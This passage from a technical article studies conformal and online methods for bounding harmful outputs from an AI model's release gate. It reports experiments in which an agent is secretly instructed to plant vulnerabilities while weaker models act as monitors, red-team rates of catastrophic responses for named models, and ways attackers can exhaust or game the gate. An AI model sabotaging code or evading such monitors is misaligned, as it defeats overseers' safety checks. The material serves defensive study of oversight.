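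For gradual drift, Barber and colleagues suggest giving older examples less weight, with weights fixed in advance. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. Weighting reduces the effective sample size. If each of the 10,000 examples counts 0.1% less than the one after it, their total weight is about 999. A 1% target then allows harmful releases with a total weight of 9, compared with 99 when all examples count equally.

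### Reweighting a known shift

An operator who knows how the inputs changed can restore the original bound. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, assume that the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for each input does not. For the gate, this means that people send different requests, but any given request and draft is as likely to be harmful as before. Let w(x) be how many times more common the input x is in the new traffic than in the old. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to general losses, and for the gate it chooses the largest λ for which

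(Σ w(xᵢ) Lᵢ(λ) + w(x)) / (Σ w(xᵢ) + w(x)) ≤ α,

where x is the new request and the sums run over the calibration sample. The proof replaces equal chances with weighted ones. Given the n + 1 examples in no particular order, the chance that example i came last is proportional to w(xᵢ). The other two steps are unchanged.

When Swahili grows from 2% to 10% of requests, each Swahili example gets a weight of 5 and every other example a weight of 0.918 (0.90/0.98). Suppose the old threshold let through 12 harmful drafts in Swahili and 87 in other languages. Their weights add up to about 140 out of 10,000, which is the 1.4% rate again. The operator must lower the threshold until the total is at most 95 if the new request is in Swahili, or 99 if it isn't. This brings the overall average back down to 1%, but not the Swahili rate. Separate thresholds for Swahili and the other languages would do both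 without weights.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested reweighting on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They created a shift by resampling the test data with known weights and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits.

| Method | Test data | Coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No shift | 90.2% |
| Ordinary | Shifted | 82.2% |
| Reweighted, true weights | Shifted | 90.8% |
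| Reweighted, estimated weights | Shifted | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more between splits after reweighting, because the result depends heavily on a few examples with large weights. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw². In the Swahili example this comes to about 7,500 instead of 10,000.

To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones and used its predicted odds. This requires only unlabelled requests, which an operator has plenty of. If only the shares of a few groups have changed, knowing those shares is enough to compute the weights. But their data had just five measurements for each wing section, which is far simpler than text, and estimated weights for whole conversations could be badly wrong.

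Reweighting can't provide evidence about kinds of requests that are missing from the calibration sample. If the weights in the sample add up to 10,000, the formula rules out answering any request with a weight above 101, because w(x) alone is then more than 1% of the total, including w(x) itself. Many of the nurses' questions might therefore get no answer until the operator has labelled some similar ones.

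The premise that each input is as harmful as before needs fresh labels to check. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives a bound for when both premises fail slightly. Apart from sampling error, the rate can differ from the reweighted estimate by at most

(change in harm for given inputs) + (average error in the weights) × (half the range of risk across inputs).

In the example, the share of harmful drafts is 9% in Swahili and 2.9% elsewhere, so half the range is about three percentage points. An average weight error of 0.2 would add 0.6 points. If some inputs were always harmful and others never, the same error could add 10 points. For losses that can fall as the threshold rises, such as the rate among released outputs, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a similar result with an error term that shrinks as the sample grows, provided no weight exceeds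 a known limit.

Reweighting does not extend the guarantee to a user who retries. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard method assumes the new distribution doesn't depend on the calibration data. Other versions allow this dependence, but their weights must describe it, and an attacker has no reason to disclose that information.

### A family of shifts chosen in advance

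The operator may not know which shift will come but may be able to list the plausible ones. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) uses multicalibration to prepare a single predictor for many target populations, with data from the original population only. According to *HappyMap* (2023), the method starts from a family of models that could describe how likely a case is to come from the original population rather than the new one. Each model implies a set of weights, and the method corrects the predictor until it is accurate under every set.

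This works because, if each input is as harmful as before,

(harm rate in the new traffic) − (average score in the new traffic) = E[w(X) × (Y − s)],

where the expectation on the right is over the old traffic. The operator can therefore estimate it for every w in the family before any shift happens. If the corrected score keeps it within a tolerance τ for all of them, the average score will be within τ of the harm rate in every population that the family describes. In the running example, a score that is right on average in Swahili and in other languages would rise from 3% to 3.5% as Swahili grew to 10% of traffic, and so would the share of harmful drafts.

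Multiaccuracy is enough for that. With a gate, the same condition must also hold among drafts that score below the threshold, which requires multicalibration. The operator could then estimate the harmful-output rate from the scores of released drafts, without labelling the new traffic.

Groups are a special case in which each weight function is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else. The augmented regression of Gibbs and colleagues gives the conformal version, and its bound holds under every reweighting in the family, with no error term. If the regression has terms for all requests, Swahili requests and medical requests, the family contains every nonnegative weighting of the form a + b × [Swahili] + c × [medical]. The growth in Swahili requests is one of these, with a = 0.918, b = 4.082 and c = 0.

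The additional premise is that the real shift is in the family, or close to it. In *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), the error depends on the distance between the real weights and the nearest ones in the family. The operator can estimate this distance from unlabelled requests once the new traffic arrives, but needs labels to detect a change in how harmful the same inputs are. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) also covers such changes, but only if the family includes weights that depend on both the input and the outcome. The operator would then have to anticipate how the meaning of a risk score might change, as well as who might use the assistant.

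### Models that influence one another

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, studied a shift that leaves the questions unchanged. They calibrated four open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. For each question, conformal prediction produces a set of answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. They then tested the models on questions accompanied by messages from other agents, all giving the same wrong answer.

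Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. Mixed answers and unanimous correct answers raised it to about 94%. In a broader test with six models and seven types of task, unanimous wrong answers reduced coverage to 70%.

Hu and Su measure the loss by counting the questions that cross the calibrated threshold. In one run, the right answer dropped out of the set for 19.8% of questions and entered it for 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 percentage points. Questions just inside the threshold were most at risk, because a small fall in the right answer's probability was enough to exclude it. The next table shows the effect on a predictor that averages the four models. The system acts alone if the set contains one answer and otherwise asks a person.

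| Calibrated on | Tested on | Coverage, all questions | Coverage, questions just inside the threshold | System acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given alone | Answers given alone | 90.1% | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| Answers given alone | Answers under pressure | 75.7% | 47.4% | 9.2% |
| Answers under pressure | Answers under pressure | 90.0% | 83.9% | 3.6% |

The 47.4% comes from a tenth of only about 300 questions, so it could easily be off by more than 15 points, but the fall from 87.3% is too large to be chance. Overall coverage was still 86.0% when a tenth of all questions came with such pressure, so an operator who watched the average might have missed a loss of about 40 points on those questions.

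Reweighting did not change the threshold, because the questions were equally common in both conditions and every weight was therefore 1. An operator could treat the other agents' messages as part of the input, which would turn the change into a shift in inputs. But the weights would then depend on how often each message occurs, and an adversary can change that at any time.

Calibrating each model separately did not solve the problem either, because each threshold still came from answers the model gave alone rather than under pressure. Coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen, 72% for Llama, 74% for Mistral and 90% for Gemma. With a stricter 95% target, coverage recovered to about 90% for Qwen and 88% for Mistral.

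Recalibrating on answers given under pressure restored overall coverage, because the calibration and test examples were exchangeable again. It did so by enlarging the prediction sets from an average of 2.4 of the four options to 3.1. Hu and Su compare the 3.6% of questions on which the recalibrated system acted alone with 44.6% without pressure, but most of that fall came from the pressure itself, which had already cut the share to 9.2% before recalibration. Recalibration did prevent some serious errors. Where pressure changed the predictor's top answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer 12.1% of the time before recalibration and 2.6% after.

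This repair assumes the operator can collect labelled examples of the pressure the system will face. That is possible for a known kind of interaction, but not for one an adversary has yet to choose. The experiment used fairly small models and measured correct answers rather than harm, but a gate whose risk score depends on the surrounding conversation could fail for the same reason, though perhaps by a different amount.

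### Worst cases over bounded changes

If an adversary can alter each request only within known limits, the operator can calibrate on the worst allowed alteration. Angelopoulos and colleagues replace each loss with

L̃ᵢ(λ) = the largest loss at threshold λ over all allowed changes to request i,

and apply the usual rule to these losses. For the gate, a calibration request counts as a harmful release if any allowed version of it would end in one. The worst-case loss still can't fall as the threshold rises, so the proof goes through. The next request then has at most a chance α of ending in harm, however the adversary alters it within the limits.

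This suits images, where a natural limit is a small change in each pixel's brightness. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) note in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* that such methods do not naturally apply to prompt-based attacks on language models. Adding "not" can reverse a request's meaning, while translating the request can change every word without changing what it means. Any limit on the number of edits therefore allows some changes in meaning and excludes many harmless-looking rewordings. Small rewordings can also change the risk enormously, as Angell and colleagues found.

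Even a narrow limit leaves too many versions to test. If 20 words in a request each have five possible substitutes, there are 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, versions. Testing a few hundred may underestimate the worst case, so the threshold may be too high. Proving a bound for all versions at once would avoid this, but it requires a model or score whose response to such changes can be analysed mathematically.

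The method also assumes that the request was exchangeable with the calibration sample before the adversary altered it. Someone who writes a harmful request from scratch doesn't start from an ordinary one. Outside testers can show that a limit is too narrow by finding a successful attack beyond it, but no test can show that future attackers will stay within it.

### Certificates for a specified kind of conversation

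Wang and colleagues instead describe the attacker as a probability distribution over whole conversations. Their method, C3LLM, samples conversations from this distribution, has a judge model label each one, and computes a 95% confidence interval for the chance that a conversation produces a catastrophic response. The interval uses the Clopper–Pearson method, like the earlier confidence bound for the gate.

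They tested six models on 28 scenarios about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime, using four distributions. In one, the choice of each question depends on whether the model refused the previous one. The table gives the median interval across scenarios for that distribution.

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% |
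| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1–33.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.6–40.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2–48.8% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 45.2–73.5% | 56.5–83.0% |

Each interval comes from only 50 conversations. Even if none of them is harmful, the upper limit is 7.1%. These tests could therefore show that a model was unsafe, but they couldn't support a 1% limit, which requires at least 299 conversations without a failure for each scenario and distribution.

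These intervals remain valid when users react to refusals, because the reactions happen within conversations and the conversations are independent draws. An operator could apply the same approach to a release gate by counting a whole session as one example, with a loss of 1 if any output in it is harmful. The bound would then cover all the retries in a session, provided that future users persist and adapt as those in the calibration sample did. But a stricter gate may provoke more retries, so a session's loss could rise as the threshold falls. That would break the second step of the proof, which the four earlier cases left intact. The operator could avoid this by fixing the threshold first and then measuring the rate on fresh sessions, as C3LLM does for a fixed model.

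C3LLM adds the distribution itself as a premise. Anyone with the questions, the sampling rules and access to the model can repeat the test and check the interval for that distribution. The test doesn't show whether real attackers behave that way, and past attacks give only partial evidence. An attacker who finds one successful conversation and keeps repeating it is sampling from a different distribution, in which the rate of harm could be close to 100%.

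## Guarantees that hold whatever requests arrive

An operator who moves the threshold whenever the gate lets harm through needs no description of future attackers. This gives an online guarantee, which holds for every sequence of requests. The setting is a game with four steps per request.

1. An adversary chooses the request, knowing every earlier request, answer, refusal and threshold.
2. The model writes a draft, and the gate releases it if its risk score is below the current threshold λ.
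3. If the gate released the output, a judge labels it. The harm is 1 for a released harmful output and 0 for a harmless one or a refusal.
4. The gate adjusts λ.

If a guarantee holds when one person picks every request to do as much damage as possible, it also holds for any mixture of attackers and honest users. The operator can also change the model or the risk score between requests without losing the guarantee.

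### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the basic update for prediction sets. For the gate it is

λ ← λ + η(α − harm),

where η is a step size. With α = 1% and η = 0.01, each request without harm raises the threshold by 0.0001 and each harmful output lowers it by 0.0099, so one harmful output cancels 99 requests without harm.

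Gibbs and Candès adjust the error level from which they compute a threshold. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applies the update directly to the number that controls a decision, such as how much room a robot gives pedestrians. Its theorem requires that at least one setting of that number be safe. The gate meets this requirement because it refuses everything when λ ≤ 0, and a refusal counts as harmless in this analysis.

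The proof is short. Suppose λ starts at λ₁ ≤ 1, and let H be the number of harmful outputs in T requests.

1. Adding up all T updates cancels the intermediate thresholds and leaves λ_T₊₁ = λ₁ + η(αT − H).
2. Rearranging gives H = αT + (λ₁ − λ_T₊₁)/η.
3. The threshold never falls below −η. At or below zero the gate releases nothing, so no harm occurs and λ rises. From above zero, one update lowers it by less than η.
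4. Therefore H ≤ αT + (1 + η)/η, and dividing by T gives

H/T ≤ α + (1 + η)/(ηT).

With η = 0.01, the second term allows up to 101 harmful outputs beyond the 1% target, however long the sequence. For the invented assistant, this allowance is 0.1 percentage points after the first day, when T = 100,000, and 0.003 points after 30 days.

The bound needs no calibration sample and nothing in its proof is random, so an unlucky sample can't make it fail. But the judge must promptly and correctly label every output that the gate releases.

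An adversary can use up the whole excess by repeating a request that always leads to a harmful draft with a score of 0. This produces 102 harmful outputs in a row before λ drops below zero, the most the bound allows in 102 requests. Starting at λ₁ = 0 reduces the excess from 101 outputs to one, but the threshold then takes 5,000 requests to reach 0.5 even if no harm occurs. An operator with a calibration sample could start at the conformal threshold instead.

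A larger step also reduces the excess but makes the gate erratic. With η = 1, the excess is only two outputs, but one harmful output lowers the threshold by 0.99, and the gate then refuses most requests until it recovers. Too small a step is also dangerous because the system can react too late. In a simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues, this caused a robot crossing a busy area among recorded pedestrians to collide with people. The long-run bound holds for any positive step, so the operator can't use it to choose an adequate one.

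Gibbs and Candès tested the method on 12 stocks, with prediction sets meant to contain the next day's volatility 90% of the time. They plotted results for four stocks on which a non-adaptive version had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On those four, the adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows varied no more than expected by chance. They report that the adaptive method performed well on all 12.

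### One tracker per group

The same argument works for overlapping groups if each group G has its own threshold, or tracker, λ_G. The gate releases a draft only if its score is below the tracker of every group the request belongs to. It then updates each of those trackers:

λ_G ← min(1, λ_G + η(α − harm)).

When λ_G is at or below zero, the gate refuses every request in G, so no tracker falls below −η. Now take any w consecutive requests from the group. The cap at 1 can only lower a tracker, so the calculation in step 2 becomes an inequality:

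harmful outputs ≤ αw + (tracker at the start − tracker at the end)/η ≤ αw + (1 + η)/η.

This holds simultaneously for every listed group and every such window, however the groups overlap.

Without the cap, an attacker could raise the tracker with harmless requests and then trigger a burst of harmful outputs. After 100,000 requests without harm, an uncapped tracker would have risen by 10, and the gate could then release more than 1,000 harmful outputs before the tracker returned to its old level. The original method doesn't need a cap because, at the parameter's upper extreme, the prediction set is empty and therefore always wrong, which lowers the parameter again. The gate has no such correction because releasing everything is not always harmful.

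Bharti, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction*, consider running a separate online method for each group and using the most cautious result, which they expect to be stricter than necessary. In their version, each threshold updates as if the system had used it alone. The trackers above update on what the whole gate releases, which removes some of the excess strictness. If the Swahili tracker reduces harm in Swahili, the tracker for all requests registers less harm and rises, so the gate can release more in other languages.

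Small groups get little protection at first. For medical questions in Swahili, the bound allows 103 harmful outputs among the first day's 200 requests. After 30 days it allows 161 among 6,000 requests, or 2.7%. Starting that tracker at zero would reduce the first day's limit to three, but the tracker would then rise by only about 0.02 a day.

### Meeting the limit without a useful score

An operator can meet an online bound, like a group guarantee, without a risk score. The gate can release an output whenever the number of harmful outputs would stay within α times the number of requests so far even if this one were harmful, and refuse it otherwise. Its harm rate then never exceeds α, a tighter bound than the trackers give.

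Adaptive conformal inference can behave in much the same way. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues demonstrated this in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* with a sequence of 5,283 scores that rose steadily from 0 to 0.5. Every score was higher than any before it, so a threshold based on past scores would have missed every time. The adaptive method produced the widest possible interval on most rounds. Occasionally it produced a narrower one, which missed, and then it returned to the widest. A gate that behaved this way would refuse almost everything and still occasionally let a harmful output through.

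Its intervals had an average width of 1.839 out of a possible 2. Intervals just wide enough to reach each true value would have averaged 0.5. Bastani and colleagues' method, MVP (for "multivalid predictor"), averaged 0.526.

### How MVP works

MVP aims for multivalid coverage, which requires the right error rate in each group at each level of the threshold. It divides the possible thresholds into m narrow ranges (40 in the experiments) and keeps a running error for every pair of a group and a range. For the gate, this error is the number of harmful outputs so far minus the number the target allows. MVP handles each request in four steps.

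1. For each range, it combines the running errors of the groups that the request belongs to. Errors that are large for the number of requests behind them get much more weight.
2. If every range has had less harm than the target allows, it sets the threshold at its most permissive value. If every range has had too much, it refuses the request.
3. Otherwise, it finds two neighbouring ranges, one with too much harm and one with too little. It picks at random between two thresholds that lie just on either side of their boundary.
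4. Once the outcome is known, it updates the running errors for the range it used and the request's groups.

The random choice in step 3 protects against the adversary. The two thresholds are so close that nearly every draft would get the same treatment at either one. A harmful release increases the error if MVP picked the range with too much harm, and reduces it if MVP picked the other. MVP sets the odds so that these effects cancel on average, whatever the adversary does. The adversary may know the odds but must choose the request before the draw.

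A draft whose score falls between the two thresholds would upset this balance. The theorem therefore requires the scores to be smooth, meaning that each request's score has at most a small probability ρ of landing in any interval as short as the gap between the thresholds. The operator can ensure this by adding a little random noise to the scores, and can make the gap as small as it likes with no downside. Harmless drafts need noise too, as in the batch method, because they would otherwise all have the same artificial score.

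With k groups, the theorem bounds the expected error for a pair that has had n requests by

C × √((n + 1) × log¹⁺ᵋ(n + 2)) / n, where C ≤ √(4K × km × ln(km)) + ρT.

Here ε is any positive number and K is a constant that depends only on ε. Ignoring the logarithm and C, the error is on the order of 1/√n, which Bastani and colleagues show is the best possible rate for this kind of guarantee.

### Ten thousand requests for one percentage point

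An error of 1/√n equals one percentage point at n = 10,000. In a smaller group, the error would be larger, so adding it to a 1% target would give more than 2%. The invented assistant takes five days to receive 10,000 Swahili requests and 50 days to receive 10,000 medical requests in Swahili.

The full theorem requires far more requests. It applies to each range of thresholds separately, so a group spread evenly over 40 ranges would need 400,000. With four groups and 40 ranges, C is also above 50, which multiplies the requirement by at least 2,500. When the target rate is low, the proof's bound is looser than necessary. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the observed rate after 10,000 requests would typically be off by only 0.1 percentage points.

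In experiments, MVP does much better than its theorem guarantees. Bastani and colleagues ran it on 20 years of prices for one stock, with a target coverage of 90%. They defined 20 overlapping groups by whether the number of the trading day was divisible by 1, 2 and so on up to 20, and added noise for each group a day belonged to. MVP's coverage was close to 90% in every group. Adaptive conformal inference came close overall but fell short in most of the other groups, by as much as 10 to 20 percentage points.

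They also calibrated on Californian incomes and tested on Pennsylvanian ones without giving either method any information about the change. MVP's coverage again stayed close to 90%, while ordinary conformal prediction produced needlessly wide intervals. These results are encouraging for a 10% error rate, but they don't show that MVP can keep the rate at 1%.

### Group terms, and why low regret is not enough

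Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth propose a simpler method in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*. Their multi-group version of adaptive conformal inference builds the threshold from a sum of group terms, like the batch regression. After each request, it updates the terms of the groups that the request belongs to:

β_G ← β_G + η(α − harm).

If the terms start at zero, adding up the updates for a group with n_G requests gives

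harm rate in G = α − β_G/(η × n_G).

A group's error therefore depends only on the size of its final term. The proof must show that no term becomes very negative. This is harder than for separate trackers because a large positive term in one group can offset a negative one in another. Ramalingam and colleagues do it by bounding the sum of the squared terms. When the total threshold is at or below zero, no harm can occur, so the update raises it. For the update to lower the threshold whenever it exceeds 1, the gate's records must count a harm then, even if the output was harmless. The sum of squares then grows by at most a fixed amount per request. With η = 1, the error in a group is at most of the order of √(Tk)/n_G.

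The update is a form of online gradient descent on the pinball loss. Such algorithms are known to have low regret, meaning their total loss is not much greater than that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight. Ramalingam and colleagues show that low regret does not imply the right coverage, so coverage has to be proved separately.

Their counterexample also applies to the gate. Suppose the target is 50% and every draft is harmful, with scores that alternate between 0.5 and 0. The gate's threshold alternates between 0.6 and 0.1, so it is always 0.1 above the score and the gate releases every harmful draft. The best fixed threshold differs from the scores by 0.25 on average. The gate therefore has a lower loss than any fixed threshold but a harm rate of 100%. This can also happen when requests are drawn independently, if the threshold depends on the request's group.

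Ramalingam and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, a stronger condition, low swap regret in every group, is equivalent to multivalid coverage. For each threshold the algorithm used, swap regret compares its performance on those rounds with that of the best fixed threshold for the same rounds. In the example, a lower threshold would have done better both on the rounds at 0.6 and on the rounds at 0.1.

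On the data that Bastani and colleagues used, the multi-group method approached its targets faster than MVP, which did not fully converge in some of the smaller groups. The group terms stayed small throughout, so the errors shrank much faster than the theorem guarantees. Ramalingam and colleagues conjecture that a better bound holds for groups with yes-or-no membership, but they could not prove it.

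Bharti and colleagues describe a later variant whose bound doesn't grow with T. It roughly doubles with each added group, however, and with 25 groups it would improve on the earlier bound only after about 45 trillion requests. Their own method, POGO, avoids choosing a step size. It runs a betting game for each group, stakes part of the game's wealth on the direction of the next error, and uses the bet as the group's term. Its bound on the error in a group is

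(U + √(2 × n_G × α(1 − α) × U)) / n_G,

where U grows with the logarithms of T and the number of groups. The factor α under the square root makes the bound much tighter when the target is low. For the invented assistant's first day, U is about 19. The next table applies each bound to that day. The separate trackers start at 1 with η = 0.01, and the multi-group method uses η = 1.

| Group | Excess over 1%, separate trackers | Excess, multi-group method | Excess, POGO |
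|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.10 points | 0.63 points | 0.21 points |
| Medical | 1.0 points | 6.3 points | 0.81 points |
| Swahili | 5.1 points | 31 points | 2.3 points |
| Swahili and medical | 51 points | No limit | 14 points |

With η = 0.1, the trackers' excess would be about a tenth as large, so they can give the tightest limits on harm. But they don't guarantee any limit on needless refusals. The other two methods also limit how far the recorded error rate can fall below the target, which rules out refusing everything indefinitely.

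POGO's results show how hard it is to meet a 1% limit. In tests on hospital stays and stock prices, with coverage targets from 95% to 99%, its intervals were slightly narrower than those of the methods it was compared with, but its coverage fell one to two percentage points short of the targets. With a 1% limit on harmful outputs, a shortfall of that size would mean an actual rate of 2% to 3%.

### Calibrated scores are harder to maintain

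An operator might prefer to update a multicalibrated probability of harm online and release drafts for which that probability is low. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, for some lists of groups, every forecasting method has sequences on which its total calibration error over T rounds is at least of order T^(2/3). The average error per round then shrinks no faster than T^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, an average error of one percentage point takes a million requests, and an error of 0.1 points takes a billion. Existing algorithms match this rate up to logarithmic factors.

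The proof doesn't need an adversary who reacts to the forecasts. Each round, the forecaster sees the true probability of the event, which cycles through a grid of values between 1/4 and 3/4. A forecaster who reports these probabilities truthfully uses many different values, and chance errors accumulate separately at each one. A forecaster could instead shift some forecasts away from the truth so that errors cancel, but measuring errors separately on three groups of rounds reveals this: those where the forecast is well above the truth, well below it, and about right.

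Membership in these groups depends on the forecast. If membership depends only on the request, as with languages and topics, the same limit applies to some lists whose length grows roughly as the cube of log T. For a fixed list of such groups, multicalibration is no harder than ordinary calibration, apart from a factor that can double with each added group. The best possible rate for ordinary calibration is unknown, but it is slightly better than T^(2/3).

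The result does not limit methods that control coverage or harm at a fixed target, and the trackers' average excess shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The difference arises because a forecaster has to round probabilities to a grid. A finer grid reduces rounding error but leaves fewer rounds at each value to average out random variation, and balancing these two effects gives the rate T^(2/3). A gate has the same target α at every threshold, so it has no such rounding error, and MVP can keep 40 ranges however long the sequence grows.

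### What an online guarantee leaves open

The bound on the frequency of harm does not rule out harm on the next request. An adversary who knows that λ is 0.4 and has a harmful request that scores 0.3 will get a harmful answer. A window of 1,000 requests can contain 111 harmful outputs, or 11.1%, if the tracker is at 1 when the window starts.

The chance of harm on the next request can differ from the target even when nobody is attacking. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, note that with a fixed step the threshold never stops moving, so the true error rate keeps fluctuating around the target. They show that some of this fluctuation is unavoidable if the observed rate must stay very close to the target on both sides. A gate with a true rate of exactly 1% would typically let through about 31 more or fewer than 1,000 harmful outputs in 100,000 requests. A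 method that guarantees a smaller deviation has to offset chance variation by being too strict after a run with many harmful outputs and too lenient after a run with few.

Gui and colleagues prove that this drawback appears when the permitted gap shrinks faster than 1/√T. With a looser limit, their method can use the ordinary conformal threshold and override it only when the running total might otherwise exceed the limit. For the gate, the override could refuse a request only when one more harmful output would take the total above αt + 0.5√t after t requests. On the first day, this limits the excess to 158 outputs, or 0.16 percentage points. That is about five times the typical chance variation, so the override would rarely act on ordinary traffic. Because the override only adds refusals, the marginal guarantee for exchangeable requests still holds. The operator could keep such a count for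 every listed group.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how severe the harmful outputs are. The 1,000 permitted each day could be rude remarks or instructions for a weapon. An operator can give severe harms their own tracker with a much lower target, but the tracker reacts only after harm has occurred. Even if the tracker starts at zero with a target of one in a million, the bound still allows at least one severe output, and even one could be unacceptable.

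As with the earlier group guarantees, harmful outputs can still be concentrated in an unlisted overlap between groups, such as medical questions in Swahili, and an adaptive attacker can search for such overlaps.

An attacker can also make the gate refuse honest users while the guarantee still holds. Suppose the single-threshold gate has η = 0.01 and the attacker's harmful drafts score 0. A burst of 102 requests from the attacker lowers the threshold to −0.0098. The gate then refuses the next 99 requests, by which time the threshold has risen to 0.0001 and the attacker can get another harmful output. By repeating this cycle, the attacker gets about 1,100 harmful outputs in the first day, and the gate refuses all 98,900 other requests. The harm rate is 1.1%, which is within the bound.

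Group trackers can contain this attack. If the attacker writes only in Swahili, the Swahili tracker stays near zero while the tracker for all requests recovers within about 10,000 requests. Giving each account its own tracker would contain the attack further, although the attacker can open more accounts. With a step of 0.5, an account's tracker drops below zero after three harmful outputs, before the account has changed the shared threshold much.

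Any gate that can't distinguish attackers' requests from honest ones may have to refuse most honest requests to meet its target. Suppose attackers send a share b of the requests and all of their drafts are harmful. If the gate releases a share p of all drafts, the harm rate is b × p, so meeting a target of α requires p to be at most α/b. With a 1% target and 10% of requests from attackers, the gate must refuse at least 90% of honest requests. Only a better risk score or a way to identify attackers can reduce these refusals.

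### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply conformal decision theory to AI agents that weaker models supervise. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, chooses among several proposed actions, one of which is a safe baseline such as doing nothing. The agent rates how useful each action is. Several overseers also score each action, and the penalty for an action is the total difference between their scores for it and for the baseline. The system picks the action with the highest value of

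usefulness − λ × penalty.

Here a higher λ means more caution, so the update has the opposite sign: λ rises after a violation and falls otherwise. The theorem bounds the violation rate over the first T actions by

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T,

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is the level of caution at which the baseline always wins. Good overseers keep λ̄ low. If their scores barely distinguish a harmful action from the baseline, λ̄ is very high and the bound is weak. If they don't distinguish them at all, no amount of caution rules the action out and the theorem does not apply.

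In the main experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three fixes for each of 300 real software issues. For the most thorough fix, there was a 50% chance that the agent was secretly instructed to insert a vulnerability. The quickest fix was always clean and served as the baseline. Ten instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each fix, and each instance saw only four randomly chosen files from the project.

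| Rule | Fixes with a planted vulnerability | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most useful fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rates follow the targets closely, but this is mostly because of the update rule and is little evidence of how well the overseers work. If the system had chosen the most thorough fix for a random 9.1% of issues and the baseline for the rest, it would also have had a 5.0% violation rate and solved about 13.5% of issues. With the overseers it solved 14.3%, which is two or three more issues out of 300.

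The update does help when conditions change. When the share of sabotaged fixes jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, the violation rate stayed within about two percentage points of the target. With a majority vote of overseers that had its own adaptive threshold, the rate went far above the target.

Overman and Bayati also tested the method on text-based games with annotated ethical violations, using runs of 100 steps. In one game, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% gave average violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. At the 15% target, the agent earned about as much reward as it did without oversight. The loss counted only violations beyond those of the least harmful option, so an unavoidable violation added nothing to the loss.

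Overman and Bayati extend the theorem to verdicts that arrive late. A delay of up to D rounds adds D/T to the bound after T rounds. If the invented assistant's judge took a day to label each output, D would be 100,000, and the bound would be 3.3 percentage points higher after 30 days. They caution that a method that controls a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, and recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

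## Outputs nobody checks and judges that err

Every guarantee so far limits harm as a judge labels it. The group trackers and the other online methods need a verdict on every output soon after it is released. For the invented assistant, that could mean close to 100,000 verdicts a day, and some of them will be wrong.

### Random audits

The operator can check a random sample instead. Suppose it checks each released output with probability π and counts each harm it finds as 1/π harms. If π is 1%, one found harm stands for 100. After each request in group G, the tracker becomes

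λ_G ← min(1, λ_G + η(α − (found harm)/π)).

A harmful output has a chance π of adding 1/π to the count, so on average it adds 1, just as it would if the operator checked everything. Over n requests from the group, the weighted count is at most αn + (tracker at the start − tracker at the end)/η, as before. The tracker starts no higher than 1. It can now fall almost to −η/π, because a single found harm can lower it by nearly that much. The weighted count is therefore at most αn + 1/η + 1/π. Averaging over the random choice of checks turns the weighted count into the number of harmful outputs, so

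expected harm rate in G ≤ α + (1/η + 1/π)/n.

With η = π = 1%, the allowance is 200 harmful outputs. The assistant gets 2,000 Swahili requests a day, so the allowance is 10 percentage points after one day and 0.1 points after 100 days. Judges would label only about 20 Swahili outputs a day.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, derived the same bound for a robot that only sometimes receives a human expert's correction, using a slightly different update. They state the bound for every run, but their proof averages over which labels arrive. The bound can't hold in every run, because if the first 300 outputs are all harmful and π is 1%, there is a 5% chance that nobody checks any of them, and the excess is already 297. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, state a similar guarantee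 explicitly as an average.

Chance matters even over long periods. At a true rate of 1%, the assistant would release 2,000 harmful Swahili outputs in a hundred days, and judges would find about 20 of them. Random variation in the number found can move the actual rate by about 0.2 points, twice the allowance in the bound.

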